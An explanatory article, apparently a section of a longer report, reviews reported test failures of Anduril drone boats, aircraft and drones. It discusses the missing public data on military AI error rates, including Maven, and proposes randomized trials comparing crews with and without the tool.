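In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* and a separate Reuters investigation described failures in tests of Anduril equipment. Several of the incidents had nothing to do with military AI, although some retellings treat them as a judgment on it.

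The incident closest to an autonomy failure happened during a Navy test in May, when more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped and idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post that retells the Journal's account, adds that the boats had rejected their inputs, that crews were towing them to shore until the next morning, and that four sailors raised concerns in a follow-up report. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Lattice is autonomy software, but these accounts don't show that an AI model misjudged anything. Stopping may even be a sensible response to a fault on a boat, unlike on a small aeroplane, which comes down if its engine stops.

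Two of the aircraft incidents were hardware failures. A mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter jet before a planned flight in August. A Ghost X helicopter drone crashed during Army training in Germany in January, and Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction that it said it had fixed (DroneXL, 2025). An interceptor drone also crashed in August and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, during tests, one Altius drone fell 2.4 kilometres over a Florida air base and another spiralled into the ground. These accounts don't attribute the interceptor or Altius crashes to an AI model.

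Anduril replied that it tests its systems to the limit to learn from failures. The company is right that a test programme with no failures may have been too easy, but it didn't give a failure rate. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents it had documented were isolated examples across hundreds of tests, while the company's blog post described the reported failures as a tiny fraction of thousands. Six failures in 300 tests would be 2 per cent, and six in 3,000 would be 0.2 per cent. Neither rate would be very useful, because each would combine boats, a jet and a helicopter, and journalists may not have found every failure.

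For each vehicle, a buyer would need a count of failures in tests that deliberately exceeded its limits, which show where those limits are, and a separate count of failures under normal conditions, which show how often the vehicle might fail when a crew is relying on it.

### What the public record lacks

No armed force publishes error rates for each task its AI tools perform. Useful figures for Maven would include the share of military vehicles it misses in snow and the share of its summaries that contain an unsupported statement.

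Counts of near misses, such as the false report on the Chinese ship, are also lacking. The Defense Department may not be recording lessons from buying AI either. Its officials told GAO they weren't ready to share such lessons with other agencies because department policy didn't require anyone to collect them.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison between crews with the tool and crews without it. The published Maven figures compare the software with analysts working alone, so they don't show whether analysts make fewer mistakes when they use Maven. Analysts could make fewer mistakes with Maven even if it is less accurate than they are, provided it makes different errors.

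An exercise could measure how the tool affects error rates by randomly assigning crews to work with or without it on the same cases, including some with outdated records. If crews without the tool got 10 per cent of cases wrong and the tool halved that, about 430 independent cases in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 per cent would require about 3,200 cases in each group. Cases handled by the same analyst are not fully independent, so a real trial would need more cases and many analysts.

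Secrecy explains part of the gap, because an enemy could exploit a published weakness. But a military could keep the details classified and still publish how many trials independent testers ran for each broad task, the failure-rate limit they set beforehand, and whether the system stayed below it.
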